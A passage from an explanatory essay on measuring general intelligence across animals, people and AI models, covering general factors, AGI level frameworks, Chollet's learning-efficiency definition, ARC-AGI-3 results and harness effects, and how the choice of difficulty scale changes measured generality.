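They also disagree about how much of the weakness comes from poor tests. Random error in two tests lowers the correlation between them. If half the variance in each test were noise, an observed correlation of 0.18 would mean a true correlation of 0.36, not far from the human figure. Burkart and colleagues blame noise and small samples for some of the failures to find *g*. But Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues found no clear pattern of correlation even among tests of inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a tempting response. Either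 those tests are noisy or they don't measure one ability. Researchers can't tell which from the correlations alone, and would have to give the same animals the same tests repeatedly.

### Differences between species

The evidence for *G* looks stronger. Deaner and colleagues (2006) combined results from nine kinds of experiment on 24 groups of primates, and a single factor correctly predicted 85% of the rankings. Reader and colleagues (2011) used published reports of 62 primate species innovating, learning from others, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving one another. One factor explained 65% of the variance in these five measures. It correlated with brain size and with the factor that Deaner's team had found in captive animals. Burkart and colleagues add that *G* also correlates with self-control, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in *G*.

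Species averages produce higher figures partly because averaging reduces the noise in individual results. A sample that runs from lemurs to great apes also varies more than one of closely related species, which raises the share of the variance that the first factor explains.

Studies that test individuals from several species on the same tasks give less support for a general factor. *A Modular Mind?* (Amici et al., 2012) used data on 99 animals from seven primate species and 17 tasks, and found no general factor within or between species. Burkart and colleagues reply that individual results are noisy and that several of these species are close in *G*, so small specialisations could mask it. That may be right, but it makes the claim that *G* exists hard to refute, because any study that doesn't find *G* can be dismissed as too small.

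Two of the commentaries published with the review question what either factor means. Arden and Zietsch (2017) state their argument in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue that Burkart and colleagues confuse how a cognitive process works with a statistical pattern in behaviour that the process only partly causes. Shuker and colleagues consider general intelligence a statistical abstraction rather than a cognitive trait, so they think it can't show what evolved.

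A third commentary, *“Birdbrains” should not be ignored in studying the evolution of g* (2017), argues that the review relies too heavily on mammals. More bird studies have appeared since. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, report a general structure in pigeons. Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task*, found that in Australian magpies three tasks about physical objects shared a component, but a social task did not load on it.

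### Specialised abilities

Birds that store food in many places and retrieve it later have an unusually strong memory for where and when they stored it. Natural selection can produce such a memory without improving the animal's other abilities, and Burkart and colleagues say that adaptations like this typically don't generalise to problems for which they did not evolve. They treat the idea that a mind consists entirely of such adaptations as the hypothesis that evidence for general intelligence has to refute.

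A food-storing bird shows why one number is not enough to compare species. If its species ranked in the middle on most tasks but near the top on spatial memory, *G* would badly understate its memory. Birds within the species could still vary along a general factor, *g*, in their other abilities, because an equally excellent memory for food would add nothing to the differences between them.

The abilities researchers find in animals depend on the tests they choose. A battery with no test of food storing, for example, would miss what food-storing birds do best. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *More Than One Cognition* describes an argument that comparative psychologists overvalue human-like abilities and wrongly assume that skills cluster in animals as they do in people.

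Specialised skills can also be learned, in which case they aren't evidence against a general ability. A chimpanzee that grows up among tool users comes to see a stick as a possible tool, and with practice its tool use becomes fast and automatic. Burkart and colleagues point out that if individuals practise different skills, their scores may not correlate even though they all learned those skills with the same general ability. Laboratory mice grow up in almost identical conditions, which should make *g* easier to detect in them than in wild animals, whose conditions vary more. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* reports no general factor, with the first component explaining only 20.4% of the variance. Different upbringings could explain this result, but so could the simpler possibility that these mice have no general factor.

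### General factors in AI models

Ilić and Gignac (2024) applied the method used on humans to large language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. According to Krakauer's summary, they analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks, grouped into four broad abilities. One general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

The table below extends the earlier comparison of two people to animals and language models. It assumes that the given share of every test's variance comes from the common factor, that the tests have nothing else in common, and that the two agents are one standard deviation apart on the factor. For the animals, the share is the average correlation that Poirier and colleagues found.

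| Population | Common share of variance | Higher agent does better on one test | Higher agent does better on the total of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-human animals | 18% | 63% | 85% |
| People | 40% | 72% | 97% |
| Language models, 2024 | 66% | 84% | Over 99% |

On these figures, a single number ranks language models better than it ranks people. But the standard deviation in each row comes from that row's own population. A collection of language models can include very weak and very strong ones, so one standard deviation may be a much larger gap in ability among models than among people.

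Ilić and Gignac called the factor "artificial general achievement" rather than intelligence, because it resembled crystallised intelligence and they found little evidence of fluid intelligence. In people, broad knowledge is indirect evidence of fluid intelligence, because people need fluid intelligence to build up that knowledge. A language model learns from far more text than anyone could read, so the same inference doesn't work for models. The models they tested are now old, and how strongly newer models' scores correlate doesn't show whether those models can solve unfamiliar problems.

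The research organisation Epoch AI goes a step further with its Capabilities Index, which gives each AI model one number. The index uses a form of item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of items. A model has a capability *C*, and a benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A computer chooses all these values together so that the expected scores come as close as possible to the published ones. A model whose *C* equals a benchmark's *D* has an expected score of 50%. If *C* is one unit higher, the expected score is 73% with a slope of 1 and 88% with a slope of 2. Because the calculation uses whichever results exist, it can place two models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results connect the benchmarks they were tested on. This is useful because AI developers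 stop using old benchmarks once most models do well on them.

*C* measures capability as a position on a fitted scale rather than as the area under an agent's own curve. Each benchmark has its own slope, but the formula has no term for how even a model's results are. Suppose two benchmarks have the same difficulty and a slope of 1, and one model scores 50% on both while another scores 80% and 20%. Both models get the same *C*, and the formula predicts 50% in all four cases, which is exactly right for the first model and off by 30 points on each benchmark for the second. The index assumes a single dimension, so a model's unevenness shows up only as prediction errors. To judge how well one number describes AI models, we need to check how large those errors are and whether they follow a pattern, such as one developer's models always doing worse than predicted on the same kind of task.

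### What could produce a common factor

The simplest explanation for these positive correlations is that one thing inside each agent affects all its results. Spearman thought of it as mental energy, and later psychologists have suggested the speed or efficiency of the brain. But other explanations predict the same correlations without assuming a single underlying cause.

Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary of Spearman's, proposed that the mind has many independent elements and that every test draws on some of them. If each test uses a random 40% of the elements, any two tests share, on average, 40% of the elements they use. Their average correlation is then 0.4, provided all elements count equally. This matches the human figure, even though no element is general and strength in one doesn't predict strength in the others. Later versions of the idea focus on processes such as attention, which many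 different tasks require.

Another possibility is that abilities reinforce one another as they develop. In the model of van der Maas and colleagues (2006), cognitive processes start out independent, and growth in one helps the others grow. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary reads more easily and can learn more by reading. Correlations between abilities then appear over time without a common cause. Burkart and colleagues think this could also apply across species, because larger brains take longer to mature, which gives abilities more time to reinforce one another.

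Some of the evidence for *g* is compatible with all of these explanations. For example, training a mouse's working memory should improve its performance on other tasks if working memory is part of a general ability, if many tasks use it, or if it helps the mouse develop other skills. Which explanation is right makes little difference when we rank people on ordinary tests, but it matters more when we apply the tests to a new kind of agent. If the correlations come from overlapping human processes or from the way children develop, we have no reason to expect them in a machine built differently.

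Language models' scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated, but Krakauer points to causes that have no close parallel in human testing. The models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, their developers know the benchmarks and work to improve the scores, and later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything.

This last cause can produce a strong correlation by itself. In two equally large generations of models, scores on mathematics and writing could be unrelated within each generation. If the newer generation's average is two standard deviations higher on both, the correlation across all the models is 0.5. With a difference of four standard deviations, it is 0.8. The same problem applies, on a smaller scale, to the macaques of different ages.

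Newer models may be better at everything because developers train them with more data and computing power. This is a real common cause, so the effect of time isn't simply an error, but it means the factor may describe progress in the industry more than how a single model works. Comparing models of the same age would help to separate the two. Krakauer's own analysis by period suggests a weaker factor among the most recent models, though it has only a few models in each period.

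### Why a population's factor can't measure one agent

Supporters of the individual measure, such as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, can accept all the evidence for *g* and still say that *g* describes a population rather than an agent. For example, adding copies of one odd program to the population can shift the factor.

Suppose 100 agents take two tests, and their scores correlate at 0.5. If we add a program that scores three standard deviations above the average on one test and three below it on the other, the correlation falls to 0.38. With six copies of the program it is about zero, and with twenty it is −0.4, so the scores no longer provide evidence of a factor common to both tests. Each agent's capability and spread stay the same, as long as the difficulty of the items doesn't depend on other agents' results.

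Adding one copy of the same program to a larger group of 1,000 agents lowers the correlation only from 0.50 to 0.49. The factor predicts the other agents' performance as well as before, but it does not show that the program is an exception. This limitation matters little in human testing, where such extreme profiles are rare, but developers can build an AI system with almost any profile.

A strong factor also does not mean that the agents are general in the individual sense. Suppose four agents solve 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the items on every test, with the same success rate on trivial items as on very hard ones. Their scores on different tests correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all the variance and ranks the agents correctly. But every agent has a flat curve and a normalised generality of zero, and even the best agent fails one trivial item in five.

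## The views that generality means human breadth or the ability to learn

An agent's curve and a population's general factor both depend on which tests the agents take. Many AI researchers base the tests on what people can do, and count a system as general if it can do the same things. Chollet would rather measure how efficiently a system learns to do something new. Some sceptics doubt that people are general at all, which would make them an odd standard for generality.

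### Levels of performance and breadth

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the Levels of AGI, a grid that classifies AI systems by performance and generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise its levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. An Emerging system does about as well as an unskilled person. A Competent system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert the 90th and a Virtuoso the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. A system is narrow if it handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. On this grid, AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a Virtuoso narrow system, and the ChatGPT models of the time are Emerging AGI.

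Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, so performance affects both axes of their grid. Suppose an uneven system is at the 95th percentile of skilled adults on 60 out of 100 tasks and at the 30th on the other 40, while a steady system is at the 55th on all 100. If the target is the 50th percentile, the steady system reaches it on all 100 tasks and the uneven one on 60. If the target is the 90th, the steady system reaches it on none and the uneven one still reaches it on 60. If 60 tasks count as "most", the uneven system is an Expert AGI and the steady one is only Competent, even though the uneven system is worse than the median skilled adult at 40 tasks.

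*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, credits the framework with making generality an explicit axis instead of assuming it. It criticizes the framework for giving too little detail on the link between percentiles and levels, and for having no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves object that generality comes in degrees. Forecasting an AI agent's impact requires knowing how general it is, not just whether it is "narrow" or "general". They propose five levels of generality, plus a G.0 for systems that can't do any task.

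| Level | What the agent can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | The majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None |

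Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same level of generality as ChatGPT-3.5, but rate it one level higher on each of their other three scales, which cover autonomy, effect on the world and complexity of goals. On their account, then, a system can improve a good deal without becoming more general. But the generality levels are coarse, since G.3 covers everything from a few domains to half of all human ones. The required standard is also unclear, because G.1 and G.2 require mastery while the description of G.3 requires only that the agent operate successfully. The number of domains a system covers also depends on how they are divided. A language model covers more of human cognition if translating, summarising and editing are counted as three domains than if they are counted as one.

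### Profiles of human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measure this across ten domains taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of broad and narrow human abilities that psychologists built from a century of factor analysis. Each domain contributes equally, up to 10%, to a system's total score.

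| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

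Reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning account for 17 of the 30 points that separate the two models. Seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero, account for another 10. Both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories, which includes remembering the gist of a story later or keeping to a user's corrections over time. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so GPT-5's 57% is not an estimate for current systems.

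Many of the test questions are easy for people, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test each ability separately because a system can often get through a broad task by compensating for an ability it lacks. For example, a model that can't store new memories might manage a long project by rereading its notes at every step.

They also set the standard at what well-educated individuals can commonly do, rather than at the combined expertise of all of them. GPT-5 already has the full 10% for mathematics, so a model that proves new theorems would score no higher on it. They leave out physical skills and don't present the score as a forecast of how much work AI will automate.

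Burnell and colleagues think existing tests, including this one, cover too little of human cognition and don't compare AI systems with people rigorously enough. They would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a large, representative sample of adults, with the same instructions, response format and tools. They would keep the tasks private so that models couldn't have seen the answers in training, and have an independent party audit the tasks and results. The paper only proposes this method, and its three profiles are of invented systems. Good tests are still scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

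One of the invented systems scores above the human median on all ten faculties. Few people would do so, which makes the system's abilities more even than most people's. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that any two faculties correlate at 0.4, as they would if a common factor accounted for 40% of the variance in each. Only about 6% of people would then be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, the figure would be about 0.1%.

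Percentiles can also exaggerate unevenness. Suppose people name everyday objects correctly 99.5% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. A system that is right 99% of the time is two and a half standard deviations below average, so over 99% of people beat it. If people average 20% on a calculus test, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the same system gets half the questions right, it beats about 98% of them. Its profile then shows a severe weakness in naming objects, where it is wrong 1% of the time, and a great strength in calculus, where it is wrong half the time. This is the right comparison for deciding whether the system can replace a person, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know how often the system fails.

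These approaches differ from measuring success against difficulty in how they treat low capability. An assistant that does only easy tasks can be fully general on the difficulty measure, but it could hardly rate above Emerging in Morris and colleagues' grid, because doing easy tasks doesn't bring a system to the 50th percentile of skilled adults. For those who want to know whether a system can do what people do, low capability rules out AGI however consistent the system is.

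The other disagreement is about which failures matter. A profile shows whether a system's failures are concentrated in a few subjects, which a difficulty curve can't. But if one system fails the hardest half of the questions in a domain and another fails the easiest half, both can earn half the points and have the same profile. Only the difficulty curve shows which of them we can trust with easy questions.

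### Skill and the efficiency of learning

Chollet thinks that profiles of skill, however broad, measure the wrong thing. He traces them to the view, held by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that the mind is a collection of special-purpose programs. In 1968 Minsky defined AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. The opposing view is that the mind is a blank slate that can learn anything from experience. Chollet thinks both views are probably wrong about people, but he sides with the second in wanting to measure the ability to learn. He argues that because developers can raise a system's skill at a task by adding training data, no level of skill at a single task demonstrates intelligence unless the task is itself to learn a broad range of new skills.

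He doesn't object to measuring skill when skill is all anyone wants from the system, but he sees a problem when the system has to cope with situations its developers didn't plan for. His example is Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, where the winning models often fit the benchmark so closely that nobody can use them on the real version of the problem.

His definition of intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, and it has four ingredients. The scope is the set of tasks under consideration. Priors are what the system already has built in when it begins to learn, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the training covers. Leaving out the weights for the value of each task and the sum over possible courses of training, the formula is roughly

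intelligence = average over the tasks in scope of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Chollet measures priors, experience and generalisation difficulty by the length of computer programs, as a share of the shortest program that solves the task. If the shortest program that fits the training examples also solves the test, the generalisation difficulty is zero, and even a perfect result adds nothing to a system's score. Suppose the difficulty is 0.5 and two systems both reach full skill. One needs 0.1 of priors and 0.1 of experience, so it scores 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The other needs 0.1 of priors and 0.7 of experience, so it scores 0.5/0.8, or about 0.6, which makes the first four times as intelligent by this definition.

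For Chollet, difficulty depends on both the task and the training that came before it. He would regard an item as hard for someone who has never seen anything like it and trivial for someone who has practised it. The scales used for agent characteristic curves give an item the same difficulty for every agent, so a high capability on them may show only that an agent has had a lot of practice.

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet instead designed a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to hold most of the formula's terms fixed. In the original version, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only knowledge that people have from early childhood, such as what an object is and how to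 count, which keeps the priors similar for people and machines. Giving only a few examples limits experience, and using new puzzles is meant to ensure that the test-taker has to generalise.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its results

The third version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the static puzzles with games. According to *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent built to play them, the games take place on a 64 by 64 grid, and the player has to discover their rules and goals by acting. Later levels combine the same mechanics into harder puzzles. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official evaluations and 55 private ones for a competition.

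The benchmark introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures learning by the number of actions a player takes when first playing a game, including those spent exploring and those spent carrying out a plan. To score each completed level, it divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the player's number and squares the result. If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 80 scores about 6%. An agent could therefore finish every level and still score about 6%. A level's score can't exceed 115%, which an agent reaches with about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and the score for a whole game can't exceed 100%.

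People could solve all the games, but in March 2026 the best AI models scored below 1%. Part of this gap is by design. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the benchmark, describes every version of ARC as a set of tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. A low score at release shows that such tasks exist, but it doesn't show that AI is far behind on tasks in general.

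The gap closed within months. The scores below are from *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and ARC Prize's *Results*. The harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model keeps from one step to the next.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models at release | Under 1% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | Standard |
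| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 97.46% | Probably Provider Adapter |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 97.72% | Probably Provider Adapter |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 99.09% | Probably Provider Adapter |
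| 17 November | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 100.00% | Probably Provider Adapter |

With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for this kind of setup in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that the official scores use one setup for every company to keep the comparison fair.

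GPT-6 Astra's score depended more on the harness than on the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. TNW also warns against the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, since the figures come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the improvement from Sol to Astra is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still large for two months.

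It is less clear which harness gives the fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. But a person who plays a game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, and the Provider Adapter gives a model something similar. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing whole systems, including their built-in tools. They concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the harness, much as if we called a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

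About 500 members of the public provided the human baseline, which is the median number of actions among the players who completed a level. In the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than this on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games. It found that frontier models show an almost all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model generally plays about as efficiently as people do once it has figured out how a game works.

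Astra learns from less interaction than people do but uses far more resources. If its $18,817 run covered each of the 55 semi-private games once, it cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid human participants about $13 per game they attempted. Most of that fee was for their time, and the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

The results also leave out much of what Chollet counts as experience. The number of actions covers only what an agent does in one game, not its earlier training. If its developers had trained it on thousands of similar games, its score might reflect that training rather than an ability to learn. The semi-private games make it harder to memorise answers, but they don't rule out practice on games of the same kind. People also bring years of experience to the test, which makes the comparison with AI agents imperfect too.

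Other entries in ARC Prize's table suggest that the versions of ARC don't measure a single ability. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, both score 96.5% on the first version. They score 83.9% and 81.7% on the second, but 72.44% and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Different harnesses may explain some of this gap, and the squared score makes it look larger. But it seems likely that inferring a rule from examples and discovering one through action are partly separate skills.

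ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra qualifies. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. A high score therefore removes one reason to deny that a system is an AGI, but does not establish that it is one. It would be stronger evidence if researchers searched long and seriously for new tasks that are easy for people and hard for the system, and found none.

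### Whether people are general

Sceptics sometimes appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s. The theorems show that if every possible problem is equally likely, no method of learning does better on average than any other at predicting cases it hasn't seen. Suppose an agent opens two of three boxes, each either full or empty, and predicts whether the third is full. Whatever it finds, two of the eight possible arrangements fit, one with the third box full and one with it empty. An agent that expects the third box to match the second is right in four of the eight arrangements, and so is an agent that expects the opposite. No agent can therefore be generally intelligent if its performance is averaged over all possible problems.

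The usual reply is that real tasks aren't drawn with equal probability from the set of all possible tasks. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to label 1,024 pictures "yes" or "no", but fewer than 2¹⁰¹ computer programs that are at most 100 bits long. Each program produces at most one labelling, so fewer than one labelling in 2⁹²³ follows a rule that short. Nearly all of the theorems' average therefore comes from labellings without any short rule, where earlier cases don't help to predict later ones. In the real world, similar things usually behave similarly, and objects continue to exist when nobody is looking. A method designed to use such patterns can do well on most tasks that anyone will ever face.

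This answers the theorems, but it doesn't show that people are general. In principle, an agent could learn any pattern that a computer can produce. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for such an agent, which no computer can run exactly. Real agents have limited resources and learn some patterns better than others. Human vision, for example, is specialised even among tasks that have a clear pattern. Suppose we rearrange the pixels of every photograph in a collection in the same way. The pictures contain as much information as before, and the scrambling rule is simple, but a person would find it almost impossible to learn to recognise cats in them. A basic neural network that connects every pixel to every unit in its first layer learns the scrambled pictures as well as the originals, because it never used the positions of the pixels.

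Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, concludes that there is no such thing as general intelligence. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) quotes him as saying that we can talk about rat-level, cat-level or human-level intelligence, but that even human intelligence is very specialised. The paper agrees that human intelligence is specialised but holds that general intelligence is possible in principle. People may be able to learn infinitely many things and still be unable to learn others, just as there are infinitely many even numbers but none of them is odd. The paper defines an AGI as a system that could learn anything that is efficiently learnable, including things that no human could, so a system that only matched people would not qualify.

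*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes abandoning the human standard. It describes human intelligence as a collection of specialised capabilities that evolved under particular pressures, and recommends measuring how quickly and efficiently a system learns important tasks, whether or not people can do them. Chollet's position is similar, but he limits the scope to tasks within human experience. Someone still has to decide which tasks are important, and that decision would affect the results as much as the choice of human abilities affects a cognitive profile.

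The argument that humans are specialised counts against the view that people can learn everything, but less against using people as a yardstick for generality. Hendrycks and colleagues describe human cognition as many distinct abilities shaped by evolution, and still call it the only existing example of general intelligence. They and LeCun mostly agree about what people are like, but disagree about whether such a collection of abilities should be called "general".

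Measuring success against difficulty is another way to avoid the problem raised by the no-free-lunch theorems. If difficulty reflects the length of the shortest solution, tasks without a pattern are among the hardest, and an agent can be fully general without solving any of them. But the result then depends on the choice of difficulty scale. The scrambled photographs are no harder than ordinary ones if the scale is based on the simple network's results, but nearly impossible if it is based on people's.

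## How the choice of difficulty scale changes the answer

Changing the difficulty values assigned to items can change the shape of an agent's curve, and with it the agent's measured generality, even though its answers stay the same. In the extreme case, we could assign low difficulty to every item the agent passed and high difficulty to every item it failed. Any agent's curve would then be a perfect step, so the scale can't be based on the results it is used to judge. Researchers use either an intrinsic scale, based on the items themselves, or an extrinsic one, based on other agents' results.

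### Difficulty taken from the items

The simplest intrinsic scales count or measure one feature of an item. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, for example, used the number of odours a rat had to remember and the amount of distortion in an image. Such a scale gives an item a difficulty value before anyone attempts it, but using it means assuming that the chosen feature makes the item hard. If success hardly falls as the number of odours rises, either the rat lacks generality or the scale measures the wrong thing, and the curve doesn't show which. There is also no way to convert a number of odours into an amount of distortion.

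Levin's Kt, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, is an attempt at a common unit. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) asks why the letter series aaaaaaa seems easier to continue than aacaeag. In the second series, every other letter is an a and the rest run a, c, e, g, so a program that prints it needs more instructions. Kt adds the length of a program to the logarithm of its running time, and takes the lowest total among all the programs that produce the series *x*:

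Kt(*x*) = min [ ℓ(*p*) + log₂ τ(*p*) ]

Here ℓ(*p*) is the length of program *p* in bits and τ(*p*) is the number of steps it runs. A program of 20 bits that takes 1,024 steps has a total of 30, and one of 25 bits that takes 8 steps has a total of 28. If no other program does better, the Kt of the series is 28.

This total measures the effort of a search. There are 2^ℓ strings of ℓ bits, so trying all of them for τ steps each takes 2^ℓ × τ steps, whose logarithm is ℓ + log₂ τ. Each additional unit of Kt therefore doubles the work. The better-known Kolmogorov complexity counts only the length, and, as with Chollet's formula, there is no general way to calculate it. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) explains that the C-test, a test of letter series from the late 1990s, uses Kt instead of Kolmogorov complexity for this reason. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014)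 describes preliminary results in which people's success correlated with Kt, although no human data went into the scale.

Kt depends on the computer that runs the programs, since a series that is easy to describe on one machine may need a longer program on another. The difference is limited, because a program for one machine will run on another if we add a translator. Hernández-Orallo argues in his 2018 notes that this also limits how much an agent's spread can grow. Legg and Hutter point out that for Kt, the limit requires a further assumption about how quickly the machines can simulate each other. The limit is also loose enough that changing machines can reverse which of two series is harder. With a translator of 20 bits, two series with difficulties of 30 and 40 on one machine could have 45 and 35 on the other.

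*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) measures difficulty using a small language model as the computer. Each item shows the start of a series, such as the initials of the chemical elements in order, and the test-taker must give the next five terms. An item's difficulty is the lowest score of any hint that gets the small model to continue the series correctly. A hint scores higher the less probable its words are under the model, and the logarithm of the amount of text the model processes is added to the score. Across twelve language models and 51 items, difficulty and success had a rank correlation of −0.79. The improbability of the visible part of the series gives −0.68 by itself, so much of the correlation doesn't depend on the search for hints.

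The choice of small model affects the result. Hernández-Orallo fits an S-shaped curve to each tested model's results and reports the difficulties at which its success rate falls to two-thirds and to one-third. For curves of this shape, spread is about 1.3 times the distance between those two points, so a shorter distance means higher generality.

| Model tested | Distance in bits, Qwen3-14B as computer | Distance in bits, Phi-4 as computer |
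|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 55 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 35 | 54 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is the most general of these four models on one scale and the least general on the other. The sets of items also differ (51 qualified with Qwen3-14B and 38 with Phi-4), and with so few items the distances are uncertain. Still, switching between these two small models, which are similar in size, was enough to reverse the order.

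### Difficulty taken from other agents

The most familiar extrinsic scale is the human failure rate, which gives an item a difficulty of 0.3 if 30% of people fail it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe five ways to obtain difficulties from results and give rough minimum numbers for each.

| Source of difficulty | How it works | Agents | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's score | Each opponent in a tournament is an item, and its average result is the difficulty | 5 | No minimum |
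| Reference agent | Agents pass a task if they match the reference agent, and the task is harder the more of them fall short | 20 | 20 |
| Ranks | Each task becomes several pass-or-fail items, one for each rank an agent might reach | 20 | 5 |
| Reference distribution | As with ranks, but the thresholds are percentiles of a chosen set of scores | 1 | 5 |
| Item response theory | A computer estimates difficulties and abilities together | Well over 200 | 20 |

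With four of these methods, adding or removing agents can change an item's difficulty, and therefore an agent's generality, even if that agent's own results stay the same. The reference distribution avoids this because its thresholds don't depend on the agents under test, though they do depend on whose scores the researchers chose as the reference. Researchers can also hold the other scales constant by calculating difficulties from one group and applying them to new agents. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo recommend this for repeated competitions, with occasional recalculation. Burden thinks the population of AI systems is too small and changes too quickly for difficulties based on it to be very useful.

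The 2005 World Computer Chess Championship shows how much a single result can affect a player's measured generality. The winner, Zappa, drew with Fute and won all its other games. Fute lost all its other games and came last, so it counts as the easiest opponent, and Zappa counts as the hardest. In Hernández-Orallo's calculation, that one draw puts both among the three least general of the 12 players.

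Item response theory can give a difficulty estimate that means very little. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo applied it to about 40 programs, far fewer than the minimum in the table, on 49 Atari games. They estimated that *Tennis* was the hardest game, but weaker programs were slightly more likely than stronger ones to pass it, possibly because a program can avoid losing many points by never serving.

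Extrinsic scales can also make agents look more general than they are, because the same results are used to order the items and then to judge the agents. Across the 13 analyses that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues report, mean normalised generality averages 0.75 for the seven with extrinsic scales and 0.52 for the six with intrinsic ones. The difference is in the direction we would expect, but it is only suggestive because the tasks and agents also differ between the two groups.

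### Flowers and Atari games

In two cases, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measured the same agents on two difficulty scales. In the first, the agents were 419 programs that classify 150 iris flowers into three species from the length and width of their petals and sepals. One scale defines a flower's difficulty as the share of the ten flowers most similar to it that belong to other species. The other uses a decision tree, which sorts flowers through a series of tests on their measurements, and defines difficulty as the number of tests needed to classify the flower.

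| | Similar flowers | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between generality and capability | −0.32 | 0.11 |
| Mean normalised generality | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Most capable program | A neural network | A linear discriminant |
| Most general program | A decision tree with probability estimates at its ends | A support vector machine |

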